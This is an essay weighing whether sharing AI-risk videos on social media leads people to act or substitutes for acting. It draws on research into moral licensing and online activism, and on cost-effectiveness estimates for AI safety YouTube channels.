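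"The Nature of Slacktivism" suggests that giving token support publicly satisfies a person's wish to look good, while giving it privately leads her to think about her values. The difference in how much people later helped depended on how connected they felt to the cause and how well it fitted their values. It may therefore be smaller for the nurse, who chose the subject herself, than for the participants, who accepted a poppy from a stranger. Still, the result favours forwarding content privately, which does almost nothing to influence social norms.

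Motives also mattered in three later studies of blood donation, reported in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé et al., 2022). Participants wore a badge or wrote a slogan. In the pooled results, this small act was generally followed by greater support when the researchers had activated participants' wish to help others.

The wider research on moral licensing is less reliable than it once looked. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites a 2015 meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this in two ways. One method gave an effect of 0.18, and the other gave −0.05, which indicates no licensing.

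*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the results disagree. In its meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the licensing effect, after correction for publication bias, was 0.51 standard deviations when people were observed and −0.01 when they weren't. This agrees with the poppy experiment and suggests that sharing publicly may reduce further action, because other people see the share.

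Suppose that people's readiness to write a letter follows a bell curve, and that posting lowers it by half a standard deviation. Someone with a 50% chance of writing would drop to about 30%, a loss of 20 points, far more than the gain from her post. Someone with a 5% chance would drop to 1.6%, a loss of 3.4 points, just under the limit of four. Substitution is therefore mainly a concern for someone who was about to act anyway, and she can avoid most of the problem by writing the letter before she posts.

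The drop might also be smaller for a letter than for other acts. Rotella and colleagues think licensing comes from concern about reputation, and the nurse's friends would never have seen the letter. Wanting to look good can't have been much of her reason for writing it, so a post that makes her look good removes little of her motivation. A post is more likely to replace a protest march, because she might have gone partly to be seen there.

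In a meta-analysis of consistency, Ferguson (2024) found that a good first act made a good second act more likely only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others. The effect in those studies was 0.44 standard deviations, which on the same bell curve would raise a 5% chance of writing to about 11%. But somebody makes the second request in those studies, and nobody follows up when the nurse posts a video of her own accord. PauseAI asks people to tag it when they share, so it could make the second request by replying to each tag with a link for emailing a representative.

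Other conditions that researchers have linked to licensing give mixed predictions for the nurse. Donnelly lists findings that licensing tends to follow good deeds that are recent or require no sacrifice, while consistency tends to follow deeds that are long past or require sacrifice. A one-minute post made this evening is recent and requires no sacrifice. People also license themselves more when they think of a deed as progress towards a goal ("that's my bit done") than when they think of it as a commitment ("this is something I care about"). Donnelly adds that the conditions are not well understood.

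None of these experiments used AI risk content. An organization with an emailing tool could cheaply run one that does. It would ask a random third of its new supporters to post publicly, a third to forward something privately and a third to do neither, then send all of them the tool a week later. With about 2,200 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% in the proportion who send an email.

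### A million members and very little money

The most often cited case of slacktivism is the Save Darfur "Cause" on Facebook, a group supporting victims of the war in western Sudan. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) used complete donation and recruitment records for the group's 1.2 million members. According to the magazine Trebuchet, 99.76% of them never donated and 72.19% never recruited anyone. The paper concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism".

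The percentages imply about 2,900 donors and about 334,000 members who recruited someone else. Members were more than a hundred times as likely to recruit as to give. This is a dismal result for a campaign that wants money, but recruitment is the closest measure in the data to sharing, and more than a quarter of members recruited someone.

The figures also can't show that joining took the place of further action, because there is no comparison group. If the 1.2 million had never joined, perhaps even fewer would have given money. Some may also have donated by cheque or marched, which the records would not show. The study does show that joining an online group does not usually lead to donating through it.

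Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* that low-effort supporters matter. They analysed Twitter messages about mass protests, including the 2013 demonstrations in Turkey, and used the network of reposts to separate a small, committed core from a much larger periphery. Although each person on the periphery did little, together they produced about as much content as the core and added about as much to the messages' potential audience. The periphery mattered less in two comparison datasets unrelated to mass protest.

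Lewis and colleagues asked whether online supporters went on to give or recruit, while Barberá and colleagues asked whether they helped others reach an audience. A nurse who only shares posts could therefore meet the second standard without meeting the first. But reaching an audience is only the first step of the information route, and the people who reposted news from Turkey had street protests to report on. In September 2026, ordinary users could pass on news of resignations and public quarrels over AI risk, but they have less to share in a quiet month.

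### More sharing, no more trees

Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a climate experiment in 63 countries that measured sharing separately from effort. They tested eleven short interventions, then asked participants about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share climate information. Participants could then work through a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers had real trees planted in return. The doom-and-gloom intervention had a larger positive effect on sharing than on any other outcome.

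The gloomy message raised willingness to share by about 12%, while no intervention raised belief or policy support by nearly as much. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

The researchers randomised the message, not the sharing, so this doesn't prove that sharing replaces action. The people who planted fewer trees weren't necessarily those who had agreed to share. They may have been tired, having just sat through an intervention before facing a boring task. The result supports the narrower warning that a campaign can't use the number of people who share a message to judge whether it moves them to act.

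### What a minute of watching is worth

On AI risk, the most detailed attempt to compare efforts concerns videos. Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), estimated how much good viewing each channel produced per dollar. Both are involved with Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, so they needed some way to choose between them. Their unit is the *quality-adjusted viewer-minute*:

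$$\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{fraction watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m.$$

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. $Q_a$ is the value of the audience, set at 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or a useful career ahead of them. $Q_f$ is how well the video conveys something important, relative to an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

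Michaël Trazzi published his own figures for his TikTok channel, which mostly shows clips from interviews. People watched 4.15 million minutes of his clips in about three months. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, counting Trazzi's unpaid time, which works out to about 160 minutes per dollar. Trazzi rated his audience at 3, fidelity at 0.45 and message at 0.75. The product of these ratings is about 1, so his adjusted figure is also about 160 minutes per dollar.

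Abramovitch had given the same clips an overall quality of about 0.1, which would reduce the 160 minutes to 16. Trazzi had rated their fidelity at 0.9 but halved it after another reader objected. He also thought the cost should be $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked on his grant, which would more than triple the result. Unlike the minutes, which were measured, the quality factors are opinions, and here they changed the answer tenfold.

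Robert Miles's figures changed about as much for a different reason. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million minutes for $1 million. Miles replied that his grants came to only about $300,000, and that his total was nearly 144 million minutes including his videos for another channel, Computerphile. His numbers raise the estimate from 32 minutes per dollar to 479, though the higher figure leaves out years when he funded himself.

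Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, while a dollar spent promoting a video on YouTube buys about eight minutes before any adjustment. So the best channels look like good value even if the estimates are off severalfold.

### Counting what viewers do

A reader of Abramovitch and Chen's post on the Effective Altruism Forum compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out. Viewer-minutes matter only if they have some further effect, just as nets matter because they prevent malaria.

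Another reader, Michael Dickens, suspected that a person's hundredth minute of viewing does far less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel, whereas Abramovitch and Chen had found that short clips were not among the best investments. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long. Drew Spartz, of the Species channel, agreed that makers of short clips have little influence over their audiences, and pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a short view than for a long one.

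The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, suggested instead measuring how many people change their minds. In the group's surveys, an average of 22% of people came to see AI as an existential risk after exposure to its media work and still thought so later. That is close to the made-up figure of one in five for the nurse's viewers, but the group was evaluating its own work.

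If the aim is action, the obvious measure is how many people act. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed replacing minutes watched with the number of views multiplied by the fraction that lead to a completed *call to action*, such as sending an email or signing a petition. Creators of AI risk content are also advised to track how many people click on a useful link each month, since views and likes show only that people enjoyed the video. They are warned not to chase clicks for their own sake, because an easy, useless request will always get more of them.

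Trazzi's example is the small YouTube channel Siliconversations, which released a video in May 2025 about how to email a representative in 17 seconds with a ControlAI tool. He reports that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A more polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views, but the people involved told him it led to far fewer emails. If it led to fewer than 2,000, that would be less than one for every 700 views.

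Trazzi attributes this to the first video being about sending the email from start to finish, while most videos discuss AI risk and leave a link in the description. The audiences may have differed too. A small channel about AI risk probably has many followers who were already worried and only needed a prompt. If so, the video succeeded in mobilising supporters rather than winning over outsiders. One person may also have sent several emails. Trazzi concedes that counting emails could be short-sighted, since a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years.

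The comparison gives the nurse a reason to share something that asks for one specific act. The estimate of 25 posts per new person assumed that one in 50 viewers who finish a video goes on to act. The Siliconversations rate, one in 40, is slightly better. If two outsiders watch each video she posts and respond at that rate, she would produce one email for every 20 posts. At the rate of the more popular video, one email would take more than 350 posts.

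### The same ten minutes

Ten minutes is enough for about ten posts, which would produce half an email at the better of those two rates. The nurse could send an email herself in 17 seconds. A second email from her would add less than the first, though, and after that she could only add to the total through other people. Trazzi's count covers only emails sent, not what any representative did after reading one.

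Sharing is easier to compare with a donation, because both can be measured in minutes of viewing. If the nurse earns $30 an hour, ten minutes of her time is worth $5, which would pay for 750 to 1,500 adjusted minutes at a good channel. Her ten posts would bring 20 viewers, who would watch for 190 minutes in total if each watched for nine and a half minutes, the average for the *AI 2027* video. Multiplying by 4 for the audience and 0.5 for fidelity, the ratings Abramovitch gave some well-made channels, gives 380 adjusted minutes. The donation would therefore produce two to four times as many adjusted minutes as the posts.

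That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the quality factors. Abramovitch also measured the average return on past spending, and warned that the next dollar may achieve less. If the nurse is short of money, or would have spent the ten minutes scrolling anyway, the comparison is of little use to her, because spending that time on sharing doesn't reduce the amount she could donate.

Conversation is the option with the least evidence, although PauseAI thinks movements grow mostly through personal contact. In ten minutes the nurse could talk to one outsider, who would certainly hear the argument and could ask questions. Her ten posts would reach 20 people if no viewer saw more than one, and the conversation would then have to be 20 times as persuasive per person to have the same effect. But the same cousin and old classmate might watch all ten videos, in which case the conversation would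 only have to be about twice as persuasive, and it probably is. Nobody appears to have tested a conversation about AI risk against a shared post, so the choice depends mostly on whether her later posts would reach anyone new.

She could do both by emailing her representative first and then posting the link to the tool, with a line saying that she has just used it and it took less than a minute. The post couldn't replace the email, because she would already have sent it. Her contacts would see that someone they know has acted, and any who had been quietly worrying would have something they could do about it.
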